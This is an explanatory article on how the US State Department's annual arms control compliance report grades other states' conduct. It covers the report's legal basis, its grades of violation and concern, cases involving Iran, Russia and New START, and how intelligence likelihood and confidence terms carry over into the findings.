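# Standards of evidence and confidence language in national arms control compliance findings

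## What the annual compliance report is and who writes it

Each year the US State Department reports to Congress on whether the United States and other countries keep their agreements on arms control (limits and bans on weapons), nonproliferation (stopping weapons from spreading to more countries) and disarmament (getting rid of them). Officials call this the compliance report. The agreements include both legally binding treaties and political commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue written for Congress, covers both kinds. When a country's conduct raises a question, the government publishes a finding, which is its stated conclusion about that country under that agreement. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the April 2025 edition,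 mainly covers conduct in 2024. As in the title, the department uses "compliance" for binding obligations and "adherence" for political commitments.

### Why governments judge one another

A government that thinks another government has broken an arms control agreement usually cannot sue, because few such agreements give a court the power to decide. The alternatives vary considerably. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in states that belong to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which 35 countries restrict missile exports, has no common provisions for verification or compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union took disputes over their missile treaties of the 1970s to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed. In a White House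 fact sheet now at the Reagan Library (1984), officials complained that the Soviets had been unwilling to meet the "basic concerns" that American delegates raised there.

So governments judge compliance for themselves and act on their judgements. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret order of early 1987 since published by the U.S. State Department, President Reagan gave Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason he had stopped observing two agreements on strategic missiles the year before. Another example involves New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. In 2023 the United States responded to what it judged to be Russian violations by withholding data, notifications and inspections that it owed under the treaty. The State Department defends these steps as lawful countermeasures, which a state may take only in response to another's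 breach. Without a Russian breach, withholding these things would have violated the treaty.

Monitoring, verification and compliance judgement are separate steps. Monitoring means collecting information about what a state does, whether from satellites, inspectors, seismometers, informants or the press. Verification means comparing that information with the state's obligation. A compliance judgement is the conclusion a government then states.

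A dispute over Iranian uranium shows the difference between monitoring, verification and a compliance finding. In 2022, IAEA inspectors carried out monitoring when they checked about 300 kg of natural uranium that Iran dissolved at a conversion plant. The next step, verification, was to compare their result with the amount Iran had declared. The two did not match, and in May 2024 the agency told Iran that the measurement errors it had cited could not explain a gap of about 30 kg. The State Department then made a compliance finding, listing the unexplained gap among the failures that, in its view, put Iran in violation of Article III of the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of their nuclear material. Another government could accept all the inspectors' measurements and still decline to find Iran in violation.

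### What Congress requires

Congress requires the report under section 2593a of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. By 15 April each year the President must submit it to six committees, the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of each chamber. The Secretary of State prepares it with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies and must agree to the report (the text still uses the title of an older post, Director of Central Intelligence). The Secretary must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, but the wording of the law does not give them a veto.

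The law requires the report to include more than findings. For every agreement with an open compliance question, the executive branch must describe the issue and the efforts to settle it, assess any damage to US security, and recommend redress. It must also identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, as far as it can in unclassified form.

The report must be unclassified, with classified annexes where appropriate. The intelligence agencies' information, analysis and conclusions about possible noncompliance must appear in detail, at least in the annexes. The State Department warns that some findings and concerns may appear only in the annexes, which are marked SECRET or TOP SECRET. Christopher Ford, who had been principal deputy assistant secretary in the bureau that drafted the report, writes in *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report* (2010) that more than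 one country assessment was entirely secret in the 2000s. A country's absence from the public version therefore does not mean that the full report contains no findings or concerns about it.

Several provisions make it harder for an administration to let a matter drop:

- Once a significant issue has appeared in any edition since 1995, the report must discuss it every year until the government has resolved it and told Congress in detail how.
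- If two consecutive reports find the same country short of full compliance with its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States, the second must assess what actions would compensate for the violations.
- If the President misses the 15 April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress an assessment of other nations' adherence by 15 June. It too must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

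Congress gave the last of these its present form in 2015. It changes who makes the judgments, because the Secretary of State has no assigned role in the substitute. As of September 2026, the U.S. Code section *Annual report to Congress* lists no later amendment.

Two related provisions in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title give other departments a role. The Secretary of Defense must notify the President if he has substantial reason to believe that a threatening foreign activity may be inconsistent with a treaty, and if the latest report omits the case or describes it very differently. The President then refers the case to the Secretary of State for review by all the agencies concerned, and Congress gets the result within 60 days.

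The other provision requires the Secretary of the Treasury to identify to Congress, within 30 days of the report, the people and entities that credible information indicates contributed to or materially supported a country's noncompliance. With some exceptions, this duty covers every country that the President or the Secretary of State has determined is not in full compliance. It does not cover a compliance concern, the grade used when doubt has prevented a determination, so the choice of grade has domestic legal consequences as well as diplomatic ones.

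### How an entry is built

Country entries present the finding first, then the conduct that raised concern, the analysis, and finally the efforts to resolve the matter. The entry on Iran and the NPT in the 2025 edition is one of the most complete.

The United States assesses that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024, although it took steps that could better position it to make one. The department therefore does not charge Iran with breaching Article II, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It does find that Iran violated Article III by not cooperating fully with IAEA investigations into possible undeclared nuclear material and by not supplying advance design information for new nuclear facilities.

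The conduct section sets out the facts, mostly from IAEA reports. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at two undeclared places, Turquzabad and Varamin, and Iran had not explained them adequately. The section also covers the 30 kg discrepancy and the dispute over design information. Iran maintains that it has suspended the relevant rule, and the IAEA replies that no state can do so unilaterally. The department includes Iran's side as well, including its March 2024 statement that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities.

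Another heading covers developments that, in the department's words, "do not in themselves pose compliance concerns, but are relevant". Iran's uranium stockpile appears there. By late October 2024, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 5,807.2 kg of enriched uranium, including 182.3 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. The department sees no credible peaceful purpose for the highly enriched uranium. But enriching uranium does not by itself violate the NPT, and the finding of violation does not depend on the stockpile.

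The brief analysis that follows ties the unexplained particles, the 30 kg gap and the missing design information to Article III in one sentence, with little argument about why together they amount to a violation. Readers who want to test the reasoning have to work it out from the conduct section. The last part recounts the diplomacy. The Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-nation governing body, passed resolutions against Iran in June and November 2024, and the year ended without an understanding.

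The public entry has no heading for the damage assessment that Congress asked for, but it keeps its other headings even when there is nothing to report under them. In the entry on Burma, the department writes that it does not have enough evidence to find a breach of the NPT in 2024, reports no new concerns or analysis, and refers back to concerns it described in the 2011 and 2012 editions. Entries like this one fulfill the duty to keep reporting unresolved issues.

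For New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, the main text has only a short paragraph pointing to separate reports that the department appends. The Senate demanded those reports when it consented to the two treaties. New START expired in February 2026, as Thomas DiNanno told senators the next month in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026).

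In the first part of the report, the United States also assesses its own compliance. For 2024 it found that it had complied with all its obligations, treating its New START countermeasures as lawful. No outside body reviews that conclusion before publication, and sceptical foreign readers will give it little weight.

### From the White House to the State Department

The report at first covered only the Soviet Union. In 1982 growing concern about Soviet conduct led Reagan to set up a senior group on verification and compliance, and his national security adviser chaired the interagency committee that took up the work. Congress then required a report on Soviet compliance, which Reagan sent on 23 January 1984. It covered seven issues, from biological weapons to a radar in Siberia. For each one, the accompanying fact sheet gave the legal status of the agreement, the obligation, the issue and then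 the finding, which is roughly the reverse of today's order.

In 1985 Congress made the report on Soviet compliance annual. That December, Reagan sent out classified and unclassified versions with a covering letter (Reagan Library, 1985). The findings in those years were the President's own. Directive 260 lists each of them over Reagan's signature, and his staff included them in both versions, but the unclassified version left out any issue that American diplomats had not already raised with Moscow.

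The present law dates from April 1994 and covers all countries. At first, it required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a specialist agency outside the State Department, to draft the report in consultation with the intelligence director and other officials. A 1998 law, which took effect the following April, abolished ACDA, made the Secretary of State the author, and required the intelligence director's agreement instead of only consultation. Unlike ACDA, which existed for arms control, the State Department also has to manage relations with the countries it may accuse.

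Within the department, the work went to a Bureau of Verification and Compliance, created in 1999 and renamed several times since. By 2025 it was the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. The bureau relies on the intelligence agencies for the underlying facts and adds what it learns from talking to other governments. Ford describes the report as the work of compliance analysts on the policy side, informed by intelligence analysts and international lawyers, and not as an intelligence product. Many offices across the government have to clear the text, so it represents the position of the United States as a whole.

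Clearance by other agencies takes time, and the report has often not appeared every year. ACDA's editions gave little detail. Officials under George W. Bush wanted to include the history of each case, the standards they applied and fuller evidence. They also had to get the text past other agencies after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a finding about forbidden weapons might be taken as a step towards war. They issued only two editions in eight years, in 2003 and 2005. A later draft stalled in clearance, and the Obama administration published a modified version of it in July 2010. Ford's explanation for the delays is partly a defence of his own office, since he worked on the enlarged report and plainly admires it, but the gap in the record is real. In April 2020 the first Trump administration released an executive summary of its findings. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation,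 and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) reviews that summary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

In July 2025 the State Department merged the bureau with its nonproliferation counterpart into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, told senators that the two had often been at odds and now worked as one. Yleem Poblete, who had run the verification side in the first Trump administration, had urged caution four months before the merger. At the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), she accepted that the bureaus had overlapping functions but warned against combining negotiations and assistance funds with verification and compliance. The case for separation is that officials who have negotiated an agreement,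 or hope to negotiate the next one, have a reason to be slow to find a breach.

It is not yet possible to tell whether the merger has changed the findings. The April 2025 edition came out before the merger, and a search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no later edition. Congress may still have received one, because an administration can deliver a report without publishing it. If the President missed the April 2026 deadline, the Director of National Intelligence had to send Congress a substitute by 15 June.

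## Violation, concern and insufficient information

### The four grades

In the introduction to the April 2025 edition, the US State Department defines a violation as any act or omission that the US government determines breaches a party's obligations under a binding agreement. The department uses "non-compliance" to mean the same thing. For political commitments, the equivalent finding is non-adherence.

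The government reports a concern when it has reason to believe that a state may not have met its commitments during the reporting period, but has not reached a conclusion because doubt remains about the facts or the law. It uses "compliance concern" for binding obligations and "adherence concern" for political commitments.

The grades show whether the government has reached a conclusion and whether the commitment is binding, not how dangerous the conduct is. Uzbekistan, for example, gets a firm finding of non-adherence to the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments under which states in Europe and Central Asia exchange military information. It last sent its annual data in February 2003. In April 2024 it hosted a two-week exercise with India, although it had notified no major exercise for the year. China gets only a concern over military research on toxins, though such research could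 matter far more.

The department monitors possible future breaches but makes no findings that relate solely to them. For example, it writes only that Iran would violate Article II of the NPT if it made a nuclear weapon. The partnership treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 includes a promise to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. This cooperation could bear on Russia's NPT obligations, depending on what it involves, but the department also makes no finding on it.

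Iranian biological research is a borderline case under this rule. The department assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to develop biological agents for offensive purposes, and that it could turn legitimate research to that use if its leaders asked. These assessments are mostly about the future, but the entry still falls within the rule because the department also points to research already under way at universities linked to the Iranian military.

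### Doubt about facts and doubt about law

A concern can rest on factual uncertainty about what a state did, legal uncertainty about what a treaty means, or both. An inspection can resolve only the factual uncertainty. The department does not label the type of uncertainty in each entry, so the table below sorts some cases by what officials wrote about them.

| | Law clear | Law uncertain |
|---|---|---|
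| **Facts clear** | Violation. Iran has not sent the IAEA advance design information for new nuclear facilities, and says openly that it has suspended the rule. | Compliance concern. The public 2025 edition has no clear example. |
| **Facts uncertain** | Compliance concern. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, and the United States could not tell whether Russia stayed within that number throughout 2024. | Compliance concern. The United States does not know the purpose of some Iranian research on toxins, and the ban depends on purpose. |

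The Iranian toxin case belongs in the bottom right because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives no list of amounts. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Even someone who knew everything a laboratory had made might have to argue about whether the quantity was justified.

Iran's decision in September 2023 to bar several IAEA inspectors it had previously accepted is the closest to an example for the empty cell. Nobody disputes that this happened. The head of the IAEA reported that the decision made inspections harder but that Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of inspection, does not prohibit it. The department includes the episode as context and does not grade it.

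Another candidate would be Russia's refusal of New START inspections in August 2022. The facts were clear and Russia had a legal defence, but the department rejected it and found noncompliance. The legal uncertainty in the definition is therefore uncertainty within the US government, and a dispute between the parties does not count if American officials are sure of their reading. The cell may be empty because government lawyers can settle questions of interpretation, unlike questions of fact, among themselves.

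### How the 2025 entries are worded

The following table classifies the main entries on biological weapons and the NPT by the words the department chose.

| Country and obligation | Wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, BWC Articles I and II | "in violation of its obligations" | Violation |
| North Korea, BWC Articles I and II | "in violation of its obligations" | Violation |
| China, BWC Article I | "raises concerns regarding its compliance" | Compliance concern |
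| China, BWC Article II | "does not have sufficient information to determine" | None of the defined grades |
| Iran, BWC Article I | "continue to raise concerns regarding its compliance" | Compliance concern |
| Iran, NPT Article III | "constitute a violation" | Violation |
| Syria, NPT Article III | "remains in violation" | Violation |
| Burma, NPT | "available evidence does not support a conclusion" | None of the defined grades |

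The U.S. State Department's findings on biological weapons depend largely on its definition of a state programme: an effort, approved by the country's leadership, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for use or potential use as a weapon. The department assesses that North Korea has a dedicated national programme and that Russia maintains an offensive one. It does not know whether Iran's leadership has ordered that research stay convertible to weapons. It also has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted work on public health, drugs and biodefence from work that the convention would prohibit. Because the department has not established leadership approval, it grades Iran's case as a concern.

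The public evidence explains the difference less well. Most of what the department says publicly about North Korea concerns capability. The country can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins, can edit genes with tools such as CRISPR, and could probably deliver agents with sprayers or poison pens. The department offers no public evidence for its statement that a weapons programme exists. There is more historical evidence on Russia, since President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run such a programme. For recent conduct, the department cites Russia's uninformative declarations and the renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. But it says only that the modernized sites "could support" an offensive programme. Someone with just these facts might reasonably have settled on a concern. The determinations probably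 rest on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check them.

China's entry contains the phrase about insufficient information. Article II of the BWC requires a state to destroy its old biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. The department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and it has no information showing that China dismantled it. That falls a little short of the definition of a compliance concern, because missing proof of destruction is not quite a reason to believe that any of the programme survives. Russia has not documented the end of the Soviet programme either, but the department finds a violation of Article II because it assesses that Russia absorbed the programme and continued it.

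The dates in China's entry also suggest a past breach that the public finding does not include. China joined the convention in 1984, so if its offensive programme lasted until at least the late 1980s, it was in breach of Article I for several years after joining. One explanation for the omission is that the edition covers 2024, but the department does carry an old finding forward for North Korea, which it says was violating Articles II and III of the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

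Some of the drafting is also loose. The department writes in the finding that China "previously engaged" in activities with potential weapons applications, but writes in the analysis that Chinese military medical institutions did such research in 2024. Under the department's definition, a compliance concern must be about the reporting period, so the sentence in the analysis supports the grade better than the one in the finding.

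The wording on Burma is harder to classify because "does not support a conclusion" that Burma violated the NPT is weaker than a finding that Burma complied. The evidence might be thin because Burma did nothing wrong in 2024, or because the United States had little way of finding out. The department remains concerned about Burma's openness regarding past nuclear work, but this is not a compliance concern in the defined sense because it relates to transparency and to earlier years.

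The department finds Syria in violation because it never declared the reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel destroyed in 2007. The finding still stood after Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, because the obligation belongs to the state. The department is also concerned that undeclared nuclear material might still exist in Syria, but it does not call that a violation.

### Why a refusal is easier to grade than a hidden stockpile

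The Syrian entry follows a pattern that recurs throughout the 2025 edition. Officials find a violation more readily when a state has failed to meet an obligation to declare something, answer a question or allow access than when they have to judge what the state possesses.

Under its safeguards arrangements with the IAEA, Iran must send preliminary design information on a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. To find a breach, the department needed to know that Iran had made such a decision and that the information had not arrived. Neither fact required intelligence from spies or satellites. Iran's atomic energy organization disclosed the decision in June 2023, when it announced that it had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. The IAEA reported in November 2024 that it had received no design information for them.

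The finding about unexplained uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin has a similar structure. Iran has a duty to cooperate with the investigation, so the lack of an adequate explanation is enough for the department to find a breach, without proof of what Iran did at those sites. In 2023, Iran gave the IAEA a possible explanation for the particles found at a third location, Marivan. The agency then stopped treating the matter as outstanding, although it did not change its assessment that undeclared nuclear work had taken place there.

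The BWC has no inspectorate and no duty to answer comparable to that in nuclear safeguards agreements, so silence that would breach such an agreement is at most one more reason for doubt under the BWC. Members fill in annual forms on relevant activities, but only as a political commitment. Iran has submitted forms twice since 2011, both times incomplete. North Korea submitted one in 1990, with nothing to report, and has submitted none since. The department lists these gaps as part of the conduct that concerns it, without making a separate finding of non-adherence.

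### New START: five refusals and one limit

New START contained both sorts of obligation, duties to cooperate and a numerical limit, and the United States graded them differently.

*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law, describes how the dispute began over inspections. The two countries had paused inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of COVID-19. On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site. The next day Russia exempted all its facilities, citing a clause in the treaty's protocol that permits temporary exemptions. It complained that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

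American officials replied that the clause covered specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. They also denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for discussing such disputes, and then refused to reschedule it within the required 45 days. The State Department's January 2023 report found Russia noncompliant on both the inspections and the meeting. These findings rested on exchanges in which the United States had taken part. According to the Arms Control Association, a senior official told the Wall Street Journal that Russia could easily remedy both.

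Instead, Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. For 2024, the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) has five findings of noncompliance. Russia did not:

- facilitate inspections;
- hold the two commission meetings due each year;
- send notifications about changes to its forces;
- provide its twice-yearly data;
- discuss and agree on an exchange of telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights.

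All five violations depend on the legal premise that Russia's suspension was invalid. If Russia had been entitled to suspend the treaty, it would have had none of these obligations in 2024. Russia argued that the United States was in material breach and that American policy over Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the two countries signed. The department treats the suspension's invalidity as established, and the report on 2024 assumes it. Hardly any facts are in dispute, so readers who are convinced by the American legal position will find the five violations easy to accept.

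The words used for these findings caused some confusion. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, distinguished "noncompliance", which he called a serious but informal assessment, from "violation", which requires a formal determination, and from "material breach", a violation that goes against the treaty's object or purpose. On the day the January report came out, however, The Washington Times (2023) wrote that the administration had formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. By June the department itself was using "violations" in the title of the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Unlike Korda's definitions, those from 2025 make "noncompliance" and "violation" interchangeable, but material breach is still distinct. In treaty law, a material breach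 can entitle the other side to suspend or end the agreement. Russia alleged a material breach, while the United States relied on countermeasures, which left the treaty in force.

The department was much more careful about the treaty's central limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549, so two extra warheads on a single missile would have put it over the limit, and satellites are not much help in detecting so small a difference. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) argues that each side can probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from a distance with fairly high confidence, but will become less sure about warheads without notifications and inspections.

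The treaty's own procedures narrowed the gap. Twice a year each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile or submarine base. At the start of an inspection, the host stated how many warheads were on every deployed missile at that base, and the inspectors checked the number on one missile of their choice. They could check up to ten missiles a year, and the risk of exposure discouraged false declarations. Notifications also showed when missiles went into storage or submarines into long maintenance, which lowered the count of deployed warheads. Russia's refusals removed all of these checks.

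The wording on the limit changed from year to year:

- For 2021, the department certified that Russia was complying with the treaty as a whole. Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, a former Pentagon official's critique, objects to relying on such assurances when no inspections were taking place.
- For 2022, it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit all year, though it judged that Russia was likely under it at the end of the year. As Korda quotes the report, "While this is a serious concern, it is not a determination of noncompliance."
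- For 2023, it judged that Russia had likely not exceeded the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, but Russia's refusals still made compliance harder to verify.
- For 2024, it had high confidence that Russia had not gone above the limits on a large scale. But it judged that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit for months at a time and might on occasion have gone slightly over it. The U.S. State Department called this "a serious compliance concern".

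The lack of inspections did not by itself prevent certification, since the department certified compliance for 2021, when there were none either. The department bases its doubt for 2024 on Russia's last declared number, which was very close to the limit, and on Russia's failure to fulfill its verification duties. A state well below a limit can leave more questions unanswered before there are grounds to suspect a breach.

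A compliance concern can also cover quite different beliefs. American officials were seriously concerned about both 2022 and 2024, though they thought Russia had probably ended 2022 within the limit and might at times have exceeded it in 2024. A reader could not tell from the grade alone that their judgement had become less favourable to Russia. The change appears in the accompanying words about likelihood and confidence, which the definitions do not cover.

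Russia made a finding against it on warheads less likely by withholding data, but the withholding was itself found to be a violation. This is a strong argument for including duties to declare and admit inspectors in an agreement alongside the limit. The drawback is that the provable violation may be the less important one. The department did not believe that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security interests, and it acknowledged that even full inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads.

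The question about 2024 may never be answered. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out that the Senate's requirement for an annual New START report lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. The general compliance report must still cover the matter, but Russia no longer owes the United States any of the data that would help resolve it.

### How the vocabulary changed

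In the 1980s officials expressed doubt by qualifying the word "violation". Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had almost certainly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with its Siberian radar. He said it had probably violated two provisions of SALT II, a missile agreement the Senate never approved, and had likely exceeded the size limit on underground nuclear tests. He charged a violation on biological weapons without qualification. The 1985 findings added a "potential violation" for Soviet missile defence components that crews could apparently deploy with little preparation.

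These phrases indicated roughly how sure the government was, which "compliance concern" does not. But a finding of "probable violation" is both an accusation and an admission of doubt, and people repeating it can easily drop "probable". The current terms make it clearer whether the government has reached a determination, and they better separate legal obligations from political commitments. In 1984 the administration described failures to give proper notice of military exercises as violations of a political commitment, whereas the department today would find non-adherence. The current rule against findings about the future would exclude many "potential violations".

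A report can also decline to find a violation, rather than qualify the finding. In the 2005 edition, the Bush administration judged that Russia, China and Iran were all breaching the BWC. In the 2010 edition, the Obama administration backed away from all three judgements. It said that available information did not establish that China was engaged in prohibited activities, and used similar language about Iran. It found it unclear whether Russia had met its obligation to get rid of what it inherited from the Soviet programme. The 2012 edition's finding on Russia was much the same.

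This wording was more open about the limits of the evidence, but a reader of the 2010 edition could not tell whether the intelligence had changed, whether officials had raised their standard of proof, or whether they were applying the old standard to a shorter period. An official could also write "did not establish" while either strongly suspecting a breach or thinking the country innocent. The 2025 entry on Burma has the same problem.

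The language later hardened again. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the department's 2022 edition found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with the BWC, while a companion report reached no conclusion on whether China had met its chemical weapons obligations. The 2025 edition finds only Russia and North Korea in violation of the BWC and raises a concern about China's conduct. Summaries of this kind can easily omit that distinction.

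Some of the changes were to the supporting text. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) marked the biological weapons profiles of every country except Russia as new since the previous edition. Fuller profiles give readers more information for checking a finding. A year later, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the new edition for offering little evidence for its accusations. The distinction between compliance and adherence has been more stable, and the department was already using both terms in U.S. State Department (2023) and U.S. State Department (2024).

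### Is the report too ambiguous?

In 2012 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, complained that the compliance report was an exercise in ambiguity. One reply is that governments are often unsure and a report that hid this would be worse, but whether that justifies the ambiguity depends on the entry.

A finding between "violation" and "compliance" works well for the New START warhead limit. The department explained that any excess was probably small, why it could not be sure, and which Russian actions would have helped. If forced to choose between the two, it would have had to make a charge it could not support or declare compliance it did not believe. The entry on Iranian biological research is also reasonably informative, because officials acknowledged that they lacked an important fact, namely whether the leadership had given an order.

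Heritage's complaint is stronger against the entry on Burma. Readers have to look up the 2011 and 2012 editions to learn what still worries the United States, and they cannot tell from the 2025 edition whether officials have become more or less suspicious since. The phrase about China's old weapons programme is somewhat better because it identifies the missing information, but the department does not say what China could show to satisfy it. For Iran, by contrast, the department writes that complete and consistent declarations might help to clarify the country's activities.

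Critics who want a tougher line on Russia sometimes object to too much confidence rather than too little. In *Next Steps in Arms Control*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2025) quotes the department's statement that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit and complains of "implausibly confident proclamations" that delay stronger action. Her objection is partly about policy. A government that has found only a compliance concern can still prepare for a Russian breach.

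Clearer wording would not prevent every misreading. Loftis noted that some coverage of the 2020 edition treated a concern about China as a finding. Korda quotes Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, arguing in early 2023 that American military planners had to assume Russia had broken the treaty's limits or soon would. The department had already stated outright that its worry about Russian warheads was not a determination of noncompliance.

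## How intelligence confidence differs from a compliance finding

The State Department used a term from the intelligence agencies when it expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the New START limits in 2024. The agencies' rules for such terms are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The current text dates from January 2015, with later technical amendments. The directive binds the intelligence agencies but not the State Department bureau that drafts the compliance report.

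### Likelihood and confidence

Under the directive, analysts who express a likelihood in words must choose from two sets of terms, each with the same seven bands.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
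| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive's scale does not include "may", "might" or "could", so readers could not use it to assign a probability to the State Department's statement that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit.

Confidence is a separate rating that describes the basis for a judgement: how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the reasoning is, and how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive mentions "high confidence" as an example but does not define the levels. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, explains them in a box in its own products. Roughly, high confidence means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means credible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means thin, fragmentary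 or doubtful information.

Two assessments can give the same likelihood with different levels of confidence. Suppose an informant reports that a state has built a forbidden missile, and analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that he is reliable. If he is, they would put the chance that the missile exists at 90 per cent; if he is not, at 40 per cent. Their overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70 per cent, which is "likely". But learning whether he is reliable would move the estimate to 90 or 40 per cent. Another team might reach the same 70 per cent from years of satellite pictures and expect no new information to change it much. Both teams would write "likely", the first with low confidence and the second with high confidence.

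In an unclassified August 2021 summary on the origin of COVID-19, for example, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. Another agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was most likely. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, again with low confidence. Policymakers who had heard only "most likely" in 2021 would have had little warning of how easily the balance of agency opinion could change.

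Those 2021 sentences are also hard to reconcile with the directive, under which analysts should not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule arose because senior readers had complained that they could not tell what the combination meant. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the two appear in separate statements in the President's daily briefing and in the Council's products.

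In a critique, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains intelligence officers, found that agencies still disagreed about what should determine a confidence level and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". They finished the work in 2019, but ODNI did not release it until 2024. They also doubted that ratings of likelihood and confidence are independent, since the same evidence feeds both. Their example of a nonsensical pairing is a low-confidence judgment that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen.

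Even if a reliable informant would settle the matter, analysts who would put the probability at 40 per cent without him need to be about 92 per cent sure he is reliable before they can put it at 95 per cent. Analysts that sure of their source would be unlikely to report low confidence. Low confidence therefore fits best with probabilities near the middle of the scale, and a reader has reason to be suspicious when it accompanies one near either end.

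### From a judgement of fact to a finding

An intelligence judgement covers only what a state did. Lawyers and policy officials must then decide whether the wording of the obligation, interpreted under international law, forbids it.

A breach requires both that the state did the act and that the treaty forbids it, so doubts about the two compound. The chance of a breach is the chance that the state did the act, multiplied by the chance that the treaty forbids the act if it happened. Suppose analysts are 80 per cent sure of the act and lawyers are 70 per cent sure of their reading. If the two doubts are independent, the chance of a breach is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 per cent, which is only a little better than even although both groups think they are probably right.

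This is harder to see when probabilities are given in words rather than numbers. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent, so if the act and the legal reading are both likely, the chance of a breach could be anywhere from 30 per cent, which the directive would call "unlikely", to 64 per cent.

Multiplying the 80 and 70 per cent assumes that the two judgements are independent. If they are linked, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. A link is quite plausible in biological cases, where the ban depends on purpose. Evidence that an army had ordered a toxin would make it more probable both that a laboratory produced a large amount and that the amount had no peaceful justification. Multiplying the two probabilities would then understate the chance of a breach.

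More evidence raises confidence only in the factual part of a compliance finding. Suppose two suspected acts are independent and each 80 per cent probable, and the same legal reading, 70 per cent likely to be correct, makes either one a breach. The chance that at least one act occurred rises to 96 per cent, but the chance of a breach rises only to 67 per cent, and further suspected acts could not raise it above 70 per cent.

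Government lawyers do not publish the probability that their reading of a treaty is correct, and once they have settled on a reading, officials generally write as though it were certain. That is reasonable for a government stating its own position, but an outsider who is less sure of the American reading should have less confidence in the finding. For the five New START findings on Russia's refusals, nearly all the doubt is about whether that reading is correct.

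There is no agreed way to combine "moderate confidence" in the facts with a firm legal opinion, and readers cannot tell from a finding of violation which of the two was weaker.

### "Assesses" and "probably" without a scale

The compliance report uses intelligence vocabulary. In the 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department writes that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons, and that it "probably is unable" to make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. The department does not provide a scale for these terms or adopt the directive's. "Probably" should mean 55 to 80 per cent if intelligence analysts wrote those sentences, but policy officials who wrote or edited them could have meant something else.

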